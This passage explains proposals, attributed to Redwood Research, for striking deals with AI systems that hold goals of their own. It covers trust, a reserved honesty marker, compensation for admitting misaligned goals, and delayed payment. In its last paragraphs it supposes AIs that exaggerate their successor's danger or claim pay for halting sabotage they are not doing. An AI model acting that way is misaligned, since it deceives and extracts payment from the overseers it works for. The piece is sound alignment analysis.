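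Trust is therefore the main obstacle. Humans are the stronger party when they make the deal, and they control much of what the AI can know. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes this as a very vulnerable position for an AI trying to judge whether an offer is real. Developers routinely tell models false things in tests, including false facts trained into them. Redwood Research suggests that companies could reserve a special marker that only they can put in a prompt, and never lie when it is present. Companies could also pay promptly when an AI's improvement is easy to check, to build a record of kept promises. The foundation helps because the AI can trust its trustees instead of the company.

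Negotiating is risky for the AI, because admitting that it has other goals gives the company a reason to retrain it whether or not they reach a deal. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to promise compensation for the admission itself. An impatient AI may still refuse. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 per period, it would value a payment ten periods away at about 35% of its face value.

The AI might cheat too. A reader of Redwood Research's proposal worries that an early AI could exaggerate how dangerous its successor will be, to get a better price and make humans halt their work unnecessarily. Some AIs might also ask to be paid for stopping sabotage when they have none to stop. Paying only after an investigation would deter both, if the investigation is good enough. The delay also gives an honest AI a reason to keep helping, since it gets paid only if humans are still in control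 when payment is due.
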